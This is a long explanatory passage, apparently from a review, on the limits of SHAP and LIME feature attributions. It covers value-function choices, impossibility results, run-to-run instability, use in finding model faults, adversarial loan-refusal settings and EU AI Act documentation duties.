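The uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has chosen a value function. Suppose a dataset records the same income twice, as $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a model's output is simply $x_1$. Income has an average of 0 on the model's scale, and the applicant's is 1. There are two common ways to calculate the output when only some features are present:

| Method | Neither | $x_1$ only | $x_2$ only | Both | Shapley values |
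|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the rest independently | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Use what the known feature reveals | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The two methods differ when only $x_2$ is known. The *marginal* value function, which KernelSHAP uses, draws $x_1$ from the background data without regard to $x_2$. The *conditional* value function takes account of the fact that $x_2=1$ implies $x_1=1$:

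$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\text{rest}})\big]\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

Both sets of scores satisfy all four axioms, but one gives $x_2$ no credit and the other gives it half. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based methods.

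Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and used the marginal one as an approximation, on the assumption that features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the conditional definition was wrong and that SHAP should use the marginal version. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, and find an input's effect by setting it to a value and leaving the others unchanged. Changing $x_2$ alone has no effect on the output, so $x_2$ should score zero. The argument requires no knowledge of how income, savings and credit history affect each other in the real world.

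Janzing and colleagues also explain how an unused feature can get half the credit without violating the null player axiom. The axiom applies to $v$, not to the model, and under conditioning $x_2$ adds to $v$ because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, called the uniqueness result meaningless when there are so many ways to apply it. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features, and the conditional method gave all seven non-zero scores. They also showed that conditioning on raw training data gives every feature the same score when no other patient shares any of the patient's values. Any one value then identifies the patient, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders splits that credit equally.

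Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) proposed Baseline Shapley, which fills in absent features from a single reference row and has its own uniqueness theorem, but an analyst still has to choose the row.

They also object that the usual methods can violate symmetry in the model. Suppose a model adds two features, and both are 2 for some input. If their averages are 1.9 and 1.1, their scores are 0.1 and 0.9, although the formula treats them alike. Janzing and colleagues find this reasonable, since the feature further from its average does more to make the output unusual. The scores depend on the comparison group, which the axioms don't determine.

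*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds another value function, which accounts for how features affect each other in the real world. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are different quantities that always match because one causes the other. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, the scores are 1 and 0. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, they are 0.5 each, because setting $x_2$ then changes $x_1$ and therefore the output. This version also satisfies symmetry, but it requires causal knowledge that a bank may not have.

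### Choosing between the model and the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley scores depends on the purpose. They recommend marginal scores for explaining a particular model and conditional scores for learning about the world from data.

They tested the first recommendation with a logistic regression that predicted defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by score and set them to their averages one at a time. Ranking by marginal scores reduced the predicted risk much faster. But this test favours marginal scores by design, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly how much the log-odds change when that feature moves to its average.

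For the second recommendation, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted the data with LASSO, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores spread the credit across the group and found more of the 40 genes. But marginal scores also found more of them when the researchers replaced LASSO with a regression method that spreads weight across correlated genes.

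Conditional scores can also help an auditor. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, yet the index received a nonzero conditional score because it was correlated with features the model did use. Similarly, a nonzero conditional score for a protected characteristic can suggest that a bank's model relies on a proxy for it. But a refused applicant who took that score as a description of the model itself would wrongly conclude that the bank had used the characteristic directly.

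*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues that the marginal and conditional versions of Shapley values both have serious faults. The marginal version depends on the model's output for impossible rows, such as one whose debt-to-income ratio doesn't match its debt and income.

The conditional version avoids these rows but has to estimate how the features depend on each other, potentially for every coalition. Its scores can also change when someone adds a redundant column. Take only A and B from the three-feature example, and then add a copy of B:

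| Features in the explanation | A | B | Copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.275 | 0.225 | none |
| A, B and the copy | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The copy contains no new information, yet A's score rises and B's falls by more than half. The combined score of B and its copy is lower than B's original score. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore report different numbers for a sensitive feature, depending on whether they included another feature perfectly correlated with it. With the marginal version, a copy that the model ignores scores zero and does not change the other scores.

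Marginal scores are the better choice for a refused applicant who asks what the bank's model did, though they can reflect the model's behaviour on combinations of feature values that cannot occur.

### Is linearity a reasonable requirement?

Kumar and colleagues also question the linearity axiom, quoting a game theory textbook that describes it as "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. Without linearity, many other divisions are possible. In the three-feature example, giving each feature 0.20 satisfies efficiency, symmetry and null player, since the total is right, no two features are interchangeable and none is null. Linearity rules this division out, but adding two games together has no obvious meaning for someone who wants to understand one prediction.

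They accept that linearity gives sensible results for additive models, where each feature's score is its own contribution. Their counterexample is a model that multiplies its features, which are independent and average zero. If any feature is absent, the average output is zero, so the whole output appears only when the last feature is added. With two features, inputs of 10 and 0.1 give an output of 1, and each feature scores 0.5. Inputs of 1 and 1 get the same scores. The equal split is fair in the sense that the output needs both features, but it hides that one input in the first case is a hundred times larger than the other.

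### A decisive feature can score zero

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva compared exact Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. Under this definition, a feature is relevant if it belongs to a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. They found predictions for which a relevant feature had a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant feature had a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the counterexamples to Boolean functions with any number of variables.

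The effect can occur with only two features. Suppose a bank's model gives every new customer a risk of 0.50. For existing customers, the risk is 0.60 if their savings are low and 0.20 if they are high. Half of all applicants are new and half have low savings, independently, so the average risk is 0.45. For a new customer with low savings, the calculation is:

| Order | Being new adds | Low savings add |
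|---|---|---|
| New, then savings | 0.05 | 0 |
| Savings, then new | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0 | 0.05 |

Because she is a new customer, her predicted risk is 0.50 whatever her savings. Yet SHAP gives her status as a new customer a score of zero, because the two effects it averages cancel out, and gives her savings all the credit. An unweighted linear fit to the four coalitions produces the same scores, so this example isn't a reason to prefer a LIME-style regression.

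Other conflicts between the two definitions are less troubling. Suppose a model refuses anyone with low savings or a poor credit history, and each problem independently affects half of applicants. For someone with low savings and a good history, the history is logically irrelevant because low savings alone guarantee refusal, yet the history's Shapley value is −0.125. Many people would accept that score, since a good history does lower the chance of refusal when savings are unknown.

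Marques-Silva and others later proposed repairs that keep Shapley's formula but change the value function. One repair sets $v(S)$ to 1 if the values in $S$ guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the bank example, being new then scores 1 and savings score 0. This requires checking each guarantee against every possible input, which is feasible for a small decision tree but very hard for a large neural network. The counterexamples are still relevant, since *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists misleading scores and the choice of value function among the limitations of Shapley-based explanations.

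### What a score reveals about nearby inputs

People often take a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero to mean that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such conclusions can be no better than random guesses for SHAP and every other method that satisfies efficiency and a form of linearity.

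They treat the question as a test between two possibilities, such as "the risk rises with income near this applicant" and "the risk falls". *Sensitivity* and *specificity* measure how reliably the test recognises each possibility, in the worst case over all the models that fit it. For any test that uses only the scores,

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin flip also achieves a sum of 1. The proof is easiest to follow with a single feature, such as income. Efficiency requires its score to equal the model's output for this applicant minus the average output. If her predicted risk is 0.50 and the average is 0.40, the score is 0.10. The predicted risk could be rising, falling or flat near her income. In each case, one can adjust the model's output for people with very different incomes to keep the average at 0.40, so the score is still 0.10.

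The theorem requires the background data to extend beyond the applicant's immediate neighbourhood and the class of models to be flexible enough to allow such adjustments. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Scores can also be misleading for simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for one family of single-feature formulas, the score's sign disagrees with the model's slope in a quarter to a half of cases.

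SHAP satisfies efficiency and linearity, but Bilodeau and colleagues showed that users can't infer a model's local behaviour from SHAP scores without knowing more about the model. Sarpong and Commey describe this work as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

Since the theorem concerns the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test inputs per network. One task was to determine whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and the other was to identify features with a large local effect. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat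 chance on images.

This is weaker evidence for LIME than it appears, because the experiment used a version that drew perturbations from a narrow normal distribution around the input. By default, the LIME package samples from the whole range of each feature and compares the applicant's bin with the others. That comparison doesn't show whether a small increase in savings would help, because the model's output can rise or fall within a bin without changing the bin's average.

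Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. To find out whether slightly higher savings would change an applicant's risk, a bank can run the model on her row with several higher amounts. This takes many runs when many features change together. In one example with ten features, the method needed about 20,000 runs to detect a 1% change in output with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, even with a limit on how steep the model could be.

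### Simpler models and grouped scores

Restricting the model is a partial answer to these results. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what someone learns from an explanation if they already know the prediction and the type of model. They call an explanation *informative* if it rules out some of the ways the model might classify a random sample of other inputs.

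Exact SHAP scores are provably uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. However many splits the explained tree has, a larger tree can give the same prediction and the same scores while making different predictions for other people. This is not due to sampling error, and it remains true when any finite number of predictions are explained. SHAP becomes informative for trees of small depth because there are fewer alternative trees.

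Günther and colleagues found the same pattern for gradient-based explanations, among which they include LIME. Such explanations are uninformative for differentiable models in general but informative when the slopes and curvature are small. Replacing SHAP with LIME therefore doesn't solve the problem for a complicated model. Limiting the model's complexity and telling the applicant the limit would help with either method. Limiting the depth of each tree in a boosted model might not be enough, because hundreds of shallow trees together can behave like a much deeper one.

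Another response is to score groups of features as well as single ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that individual scores can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that grouped scores can avoid the problem. In the three-feature example, the five pieces for A, B, C, the pair AB and the trio reproduce all eight outputs exactly, which three separate scores can't do. Adding groups makes the explanation longer, and with 16 features there could be more than 65,000 pieces. *Sum-of-Parts* deals with this by training a neural network to choose the groups and build its predictions from them. This produces a different kind of model rather than a better explanation of an existing one.

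### The axioms don't guarantee stability

When KernelSHAP samples coalitions, its scores still add up to the right total, but they can break the other axioms. Suppose A and B are interchangeable and C is a null player. A and B each add 0.20 alone and 0.60 together, so the exact Shapley values are 0.30, 0.30 and 0. Two very small samples give different results:

| Coalitions sampled | A | B | C | Axiom broken |
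|---|---|---|---|---|
| A; B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Null player |
| A; A and C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | Symmetry |

In the first sample, the regression gives A and B the 0.20 they add alone. The scores must total 0.60, so C gets the rest, even though C has no effect on the output. Covert and Lee show that the error shrinks as the sample grows, so these violations get smaller but may not disappear. A small non-zero score in a real explanation may therefore belong to a feature that the model ignores.

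Which axioms hold depends on how the software estimates the Shapley values. If it samples the orders in which features are added, a feature the model doesn't use always scores zero, because it adds nothing in any order. The scores also sum to the correct total, but interchangeable features can get different scores, which violates symmetry. In the order A, B, C, for example, the scores are 0.20, 0.40 and 0. Sampled LIME explanations can give an unused feature a small coefficient, and nothing guarantees that their coefficients sum to the correct total.

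Evaluating every coalition restores all four axioms, but only for the background rows in that run. Hwang and colleagues explained the Give Me Some Credit cases with KernelSHAP, which could cover every coalition, yet runs with new background rows still often differed in their top three features. Each run had a different value function, and no axiom requires the scores for two value functions to be similar.

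## Are these explanations good enough for finding faults in a model?

LIME and SHAP can help a developer find a fault if the model relies heavily on one recognisable feature and the developer tests each suspicion on the model itself. The developer can rerun the explanation, change the suspicious feature and see whether the output changes. A false lead may waste an afternoon, but noise does more harm in a letter explaining a refusal to an applicant, who has no way to discover the mistake.

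Missing a fault is more serious than a false alarm, because nothing then prompts a check. If a faulty feature reaches the top three in 60% of runs, a single run misses it 40% of the time, but five runs with fresh random draws all miss it only about 1% of the time.

### From a suspicious score to a confirmed fault

Take an invented example. A bank's new model predicts defaults much better in testing than any earlier model did, and its developer wants to know why. For one refused applicant, SHAP gives the highest score to a column called "calls", the number of phone calls between the bank and the customer. The developer investigates in four steps:

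1. **Repeat the explanation.** In ten runs with new seeds and new background rows, calls score 0.21 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The next feature averages 0.06, so noise can't explain the lead.
2. **Change the feature.** Lowering calls from six to zero, with the rest of the row unchanged, cuts the predicted risk from 0.81 to 0.38. The same change lowers the risk for most other refused applicants.
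3. **Find out what the column records.** The bank's logs show that staff made most of the calls after a customer's first missed payment. The column therefore leaks the outcome, and a new applicant can't have any such calls.
4. **Retrain without it.** On applicants from a later year, using only what the bank knew on the day they applied, the new model beats the old one.

Step 2 shows only that the model relies on calls, so the developer needs step 3 to show that it shouldn't. If all the calls had concerned an earlier loan, the developer would have rejected the suspicion, no matter how high the score was.

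If the output hardly changes in step 2, the feature probably isn't causing the fault, but there are exceptions. Suppose the data also has a column for customers sent to debt collectors, and the model raises the risk if either column shows a warning sign. Setting calls to zero then changes nothing for a customer with both warning signs, although SHAP attributes part of the increase to each column. The developer needs to change related columns together.

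Another check uses only real rows. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, starts with cases where the suspected cue is present but the label it usually goes with is wrong. For the bank, these are customers with many calls who repaid their loans. If the model predicts default for 60 of 200 such customers (30%) and for 72 of 600 who repaid and had few calls (12%), chance would almost never produce that gap. Customers with many calls may also have less savings, which could explain the gap, so this is only a screening test. *UNMASK* then alters the cue itself.

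A single run of an explanation method can lead a developer to investigate the wrong feature. In one of Alice's five runs, existing credit lines ranked second, although their median score was close to zero. A developer who saw only that run might spend a day tracing the bank's data on credit lines, whereas the other four runs would show that the score was a fluke.

People can also misread a stable score. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants took the sign and size of a feature's contribution as evidence of which way to change the feature. A developer can catch this mistake by testing changes to the feature in both directions.

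### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known evidence that explanations reveal faults comes from Ribeiro and colleagues. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

Researchers showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Eight were correct, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students gave their opinions of the classifier, saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, and answered again.

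| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations very likely helped, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without them. Nearly half the students had thought of snow before seeing the explanations, and snow is easy to recognise as a bad reason for calling an animal a wolf.

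*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a larger experiment that measured how well people could predict a classifier's decisions. It had 1,150 participants, six attribution methods and three datasets, including one of wolves and huskies. People predicted the decisions less well with uninformative explanations than with none, which is a reason not to show developers a single run of an unstable method.

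A less famous test in the LIME paper is more convincing because it measured whether the model improved. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% accurate on websites about the same subjects. It had learned from email headers and authors' names. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers with no machine learning expertise to read LIME explanations and mark words for removal. After three rounds of this, the retrained classifiers were much more accurate on the websites. The three rounds took each sequence of workers just under 11 minutes in total.

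If a faulty feature affects one applicant in 50, a random sample of ten applicants has only an 18% chance of including anyone affected. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore explained many cases and picked a few whose explanations together covered as many important features as possible. Workers who saw these cases improved the classifier more than workers who saw random ones.

### Faults that nobody has suspected

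In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of fault in image classifiers and tried 15 attribution methods on them, including LIME and KernelSHAP. For one fault, they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time with no animal in the picture, so it had learned the backgrounds.

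They compared each attribution map with an ideal map that attributed everything to the background, using the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. LIME scored 0.59 and KernelSHAP 0.58. When they instead weighted the ideal map by each method's own map of the background alone, LIME scored 0.88 and KernelSHAP 0.78, so both methods had found the fault.

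Neither method was much use for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared explanation maps for the same image from a network trained on its correct label and one trained on the wrong label. For every method, the two maps had an SSIM of at least 0.73. An attribution doesn't identify the training examples that caused the model's behavior.

The study also asked 54 people to decide whether a dog-breed classifier was fit to sell. They rejected classifiers trained on wrong labels, but mainly because the predictions looked wrong. They were more divided on the classifier that relied on backgrounds, and some recommended it. These participants saw only gradient-based explanations, which use the network's internals to measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, so the result is weak evidence about LIME or SHAP.

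In all these tests, the researchers knew which fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user doesn't. They trained networks to rely on a visual cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). To check this reliance directly, they added the cue to images that the network had not already assigned to the class linked with it, and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They classed a network as faulty if more than 85% of predictions switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

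They tested four attribution methods, all gradient-based. For networks that estimated age from X-rays of hands, with a hospital tag as the cue, the results were:

| Maps compared | What a high SSIM would mean | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | The method finds the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Normal network on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | The method raises a false alarm | 0.46 to 0.61 |
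| Faulty and normal networks on an untagged image | The fault is invisible without the tag | 0.35 to 0.75 |

The first two rows are close, so a map that highlights the tag is only weak evidence that the network relies on it. Maps of normal networks highlighted the tag too. The third row is harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4, so the two networks' maps did differ, but a developer normally has only one network and wouldn't know what a normal network's map looks like. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

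Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely not ready for use) to 5 (definitely ready). Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4. With explanations, it was 3 among people who had not been warned about possible false cues, so they had more doubts about the classifier but didn't clearly reject it. Among people who had been warned, the median fell to 2 for only one method, TCAV, which tests whether a network uses a concept the user has named. The study did not include LIME or SHAP.

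*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some explanations may reveal unknown false cues. The disagreement matters less if the developer already suspects a particular cue, because they can add or remove it and directly test whether the model relies on it.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer work suggests that false alarms are a bigger problem for gradient-based methods than they had seemed. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks on three versions of a set of cat and dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks.

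All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark on test images, whichever version of the training data the network had learned from. The watermark's presence explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to the watermarked area, while its connection with the animal during training explained at most 3%. Yet the networks differed. One had learned to rely on the watermark, and its AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. Testing the networks on changed images revealed this shortcut much more clearly than the attributions did.

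The five methods Clark and colleagues tested included Gradient SHAP, which estimates SHAP-style scores from gradients, but not LIME or KernelSHAP. Those two compare the model's outputs with a region visible and with it hidden. If hiding the watermark doesn't change the output, the watermark's score should be close to zero, so these methods may produce fewer false alarms. They can still miss a fault. In the scanned-page experiment by Telnoff and colleagues, LIME often ranked a telltale printed code low when its regions merged the code with blank paper.

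SHAP can expose faults in models trained on tabular data. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) averaged SHAP scores over many predictions of a water-quality model and found that 99.7% of the total importance belonged to the columns that defined the label and altered copies of them. The model was mostly reconstructing the labelling rule, a fault that its accuracy had not revealed. Noise between runs hardly matters when the result is this lopsided.

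Another system, described in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), uses SHAP to diagnose faulty neural-network programs. SHAP ranked the true cause first for four of seven faults in network layers, and in the top five for six. That is promising, but with only seven faults, a 95% confidence interval for the top-five rate runs from about 42% to nearly 100%.

The way scores are displayed also affects whether people notice a fault. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports surveys of 818 people, mostly non-experts, about a loan model with five features, including sex. The model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. In one experiment, some participants saw explanations of this model, and others saw explanations of a model that approved men and women at similar rates. Those shown the biased model perceived more bias, but only by 0.33 standard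 deviations. If the ratings were normally distributed, a randomly chosen participant from this group would report more bias than one from the other group only about 59% of the time.

In another experiment, both groups saw the same biased model, but one group's display had extra charts. The extra charts lowered perceived bias by 0.27 standard deviations, almost as much as replacing the biased model with the fair one had. The surveys also compared the standard LIME and SHAP displays, but both displays used the same underlying scores, so the results can't show which method is better at finding bias. Comparing the approval rates of men and women would have exposed the model's bias without any attributions.

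None of these experiments gave one group of developers a single run of LIME or SHAP and another group several runs, then compared how many planted faults each group found. That would be the most direct test of how much instability hurts debugging.

### What an explanation establishes by itself

Günther and colleagues give a formal test for whether an explanation is informative about other people. Suppose the reader knows that the model belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as decision trees with at most three levels. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ be all the models in this class that give the applicant the same prediction, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ those that also give her the same explanation. For a random sample $S$ of other people, the explanation passes if

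$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big)>0$$

where $|_S$ means the patterns of predictions that the models can produce on the sample. In other words, there must be some chance of drawing a sample for which the explanation rules out at least one pattern. This is a low bar, and Günther and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

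Exact SHAP is good enough for finding faults in very simple trees. Suppose the reader knows that a tree has only one split, on either savings or income, and SHAP assigns 0.30 to savings and zero to income. The tree must split on savings, so two people with equal savings will get the same prediction.

SHAP fails for trees of unlimited depth because an applicant's scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for rows that share at least one exact value with her. If savings and income can take any value, almost nobody else shares one. A deep enough tree can put a tiny leaf around each person in the sample and give them any prediction without changing the applicant's scores. This is true even if the model adds up one deep tree per feature. SHAP then correctly recovers each feature's contribution for this applicant, but the reader still learns nothing certain about the model's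 predictions for other people.

For LIME, the corresponding condition is that the model's slopes are limited in size and don't change too quickly. The theorem behind this condition is about exact gradients, so it applies better to LIME with a narrow kernel than to LIME with its default settings.

A developer can get around these limits by running the model on changed inputs. In the bank example, the SHAP score for calls proved nothing about other applicants, but setting their calls to zero showed how the model treated them. The November 2026 version of the paper accepts that explanations can be a useful heuristic for debugging code, where an occasional unjustified conclusion may do little harm. The paper's result is a bigger problem for people who have only the explanation, especially if the company providing it has interests opposed to theirs.

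### Faults with no feature to blame

An attribution divides credit among features, so it is best at revealing faults that belong to a particular feature. Other faults need other checks:

| Fault | What LIME or SHAP would probably show | More direct check |
|---|---|---|
| A column records the outcome | A high score for that column in many cases | Find out when the bank recorded it |
| Some incomes are in the wrong units | Unusually large income scores for those customers | Look at the range of values |
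| Some training labels are wrong | Nothing distinctive | Re-examine a sample of labels |
| The same customers are in the training and test data | Nothing distinctive | Search for matching rows |
| A network relies on background blur | Scores spread over a wide area | Blur other images and compare predictions |

*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) studies five ways for test data to leak into training, using eight datasets and three kinds of model. Duplicate rows did the most damage with random forests. A forest can partly memorise a customer in its training data, which inflates its test score if that customer is also in the test data, but the customer's SHAP explanation would look like anyone else's. Scaling the columns with averages that include the test data is equally hard to see, because it affects every column and so none stands out.

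Leakage through *target encoding*, which replaces a category such as a postcode with the average outcome of the people in it, is easier to catch. If the calculation includes the test data, the value for a postcode with one resident is that person's outcome. In the benchmark, an uninformative column inflated test scores more when there were fewer people in each category. SHAP would probably give such a column a high score, and a developer who knew that postcodes shouldn't matter much would have good reason to check how the bank calculated it.

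## Can they serve as formal documentation for oversight?

LIME and SHAP explanations can form part of a formal record, but they are weak evidence on their own. A careful record lets a reviewer check the calculation and see how much the scores vary between runs. It can't show that a bank chose the right way to explain the decision, because several ways are usually defensible. The main EU and US rules don't prescribe an explanation method or a stability test.

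Someone reading an explanation as a formal record usually can't test it on the model, as a developer looking for a fault can. A refused applicant gets a letter, and a supervisor or judge may get a file a year later, after the bank has replaced the model. The applicant sees only the top few reasons, where near-ties between features do the most harm because random variation between runs can change which features are listed. She may act on those reasons. If savings made the list only because of that variation, she could save for a year without improving her chances.

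### Cooperative and adversarial settings

The bank and the applicant may also want different things from the explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call a setting *cooperative* if everyone shares a goal, and *adversarial* if the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. Debugging is cooperative, and so is a company's work on a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. A loan refusal is adversarial, because the applicant may want to prove discrimination and the bank has no incentive to help her.

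According to Bordt and colleagues, some people want explanations as grounds for trusting a system, while others want to contest a decision or do better next time. An explanation serves these purposes only if it is true. A human expert who gives false reasons risks losing people's trust over time, but a bank may face less of that risk because a refused applicant may deal with it only once.

She would therefore need some way to check the explanation, and Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason to check it against. They compare the problem to sorting data into clusters. Tests can rule out absurd results, but they can't show which of two sensible results is more correct. This leaves the bank with several choices:

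| What the bank chooses | How it can affect the explanation |
|---|---|
| The explanation method | Four methods gave markedly different scores for one person and one set of boosted trees. |
| The method's settings | LIME's scores depend on the kernel width and the number of perturbations. |
| The model | A linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions for a diabetes dataset, but their SHAP scores differed for a case on which they agreed. |
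| The background data | In an artificial example with two groups of people, switching the background from one group to both moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other. |

A single refusal can have 12 explanations before anyone changes the seed or retrains the model, though some of them would probably agree. LIME with three kernel widths and two ways of binning gives six, and SHAP with three background datasets and two value functions gives another six.

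Counterfactual explanations leave even more room for choice. On the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each individual. All of them are true of the model, so a bank could be honest and still pick the one that suited it best. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a set of boosted trees also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision.

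Explanations can also be made to mislead deliberately, but the argument doesn't depend on bad faith.

Another of their experiments shows that a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a classifier works. They trained one classifier on breast cancer data, where it was 96% accurate, and another of the same kind on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. A reviewer who compared the predictions with real diagnoses would have spotted the useless classifier immediately.

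Once a bank has stated its model, background rows and value function, there is only one correct set of exact Shapley values. A reviewer with access to all three can therefore prove that a reported score is wrong, but not that the bank should have used another background. Bordt and colleagues are right that the question of which background to use has no technical answer, and it is often the question that matters in a dispute.

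### Disclosure, reruns and simpler models

Requiring the bank to disclose its settings helps most if the bank must fix them before it sees any applications. It then can't pick a convenient explanation for each applicant, although it can still pick settings that tend to produce explanations that suit it. A regulator could impose the same settings on every bank, but it would have to justify its choice of background data. Bordt and colleagues point out that the criteria for choosing a dataset in lending are unclear.

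An independent examiner could rerun the explanations, and Bordt and colleagues consider two levels of access she might have. At the lower level, she submits hypothetical applicants to the bank's model and receives a decision and an explanation for each. This lets her check whether the explanations fit the model's behaviour, but she could also ignore them and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women in her own dataset. At the higher level, she also gets the source code and training data. She can then rule out tampering and retrain the model, but she would still struggle to argue that the bank should have used a different neural network.

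They conclude that explanations are useless once an examiner can query the model. This is convincing for questions about many applicants, such as discrimination, but less so for a single refusal letter. If the law entitles an applicant to reasons, the bank has to produce them, and an examiner who can query the model is well placed to check them.

Exact methods such as TreeSHAP make a record easier to audit, although the bank still chooses the background rows. If a rerun differs from the record by more than rounding error, the model, the background rows or the software has changed.

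The most thorough response is to use a model that people can read, such as a scorecard that adds up points. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) makes a similar argument about decisions that involve large language models, which a bank or public agency can't simply replace with a decision tree. He argues that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. In his proposal, the language model reads the documents and writes up the result, while a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities, does the reasoning. Experts specify the network in advance, so a person refused a benefit could dispute a particular variable or link.

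Leonelli overstates the case against post-hoc methods when he writes that they have no formal relationship to the model, since exact Shapley values follow mathematically from the model's outputs. He acknowledges that nobody has a reliable way to translate a language model's reading of a document into the network's variables, as his own proposal requires. If the language model misreads an applicant's employment status, the network may make valid inferences from a false premise.

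### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It places duties on the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A bank that builds its own model is both. The parts that matter most for explanations are these, in the 2024 text:

| Provision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Article 11 | The provider must prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and keep it up to date. |
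| Annex IV | The documentation must cover the system's general logic, main design choices and testing, and assess the technical measures that help deployers interpret its outputs. |
| Article 13 | The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately. |
| Article 14 | The people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its outputs correctly, with the help of available tools, and to override them. |
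| Article 86 | A person whom a decision seriously affects can demand an explanation from the deployer. |

These provisions do not name LIME, SHAP or any other explanation method, or require a test of whether repeated explanations agree. A provider could document SHAP as one of the tools that help people interpret outputs, but could also use another tool. Bordt and colleagues read Article 13 of the draft Act as requiring transparency without specifying what that meant technically. The final article is just as general.

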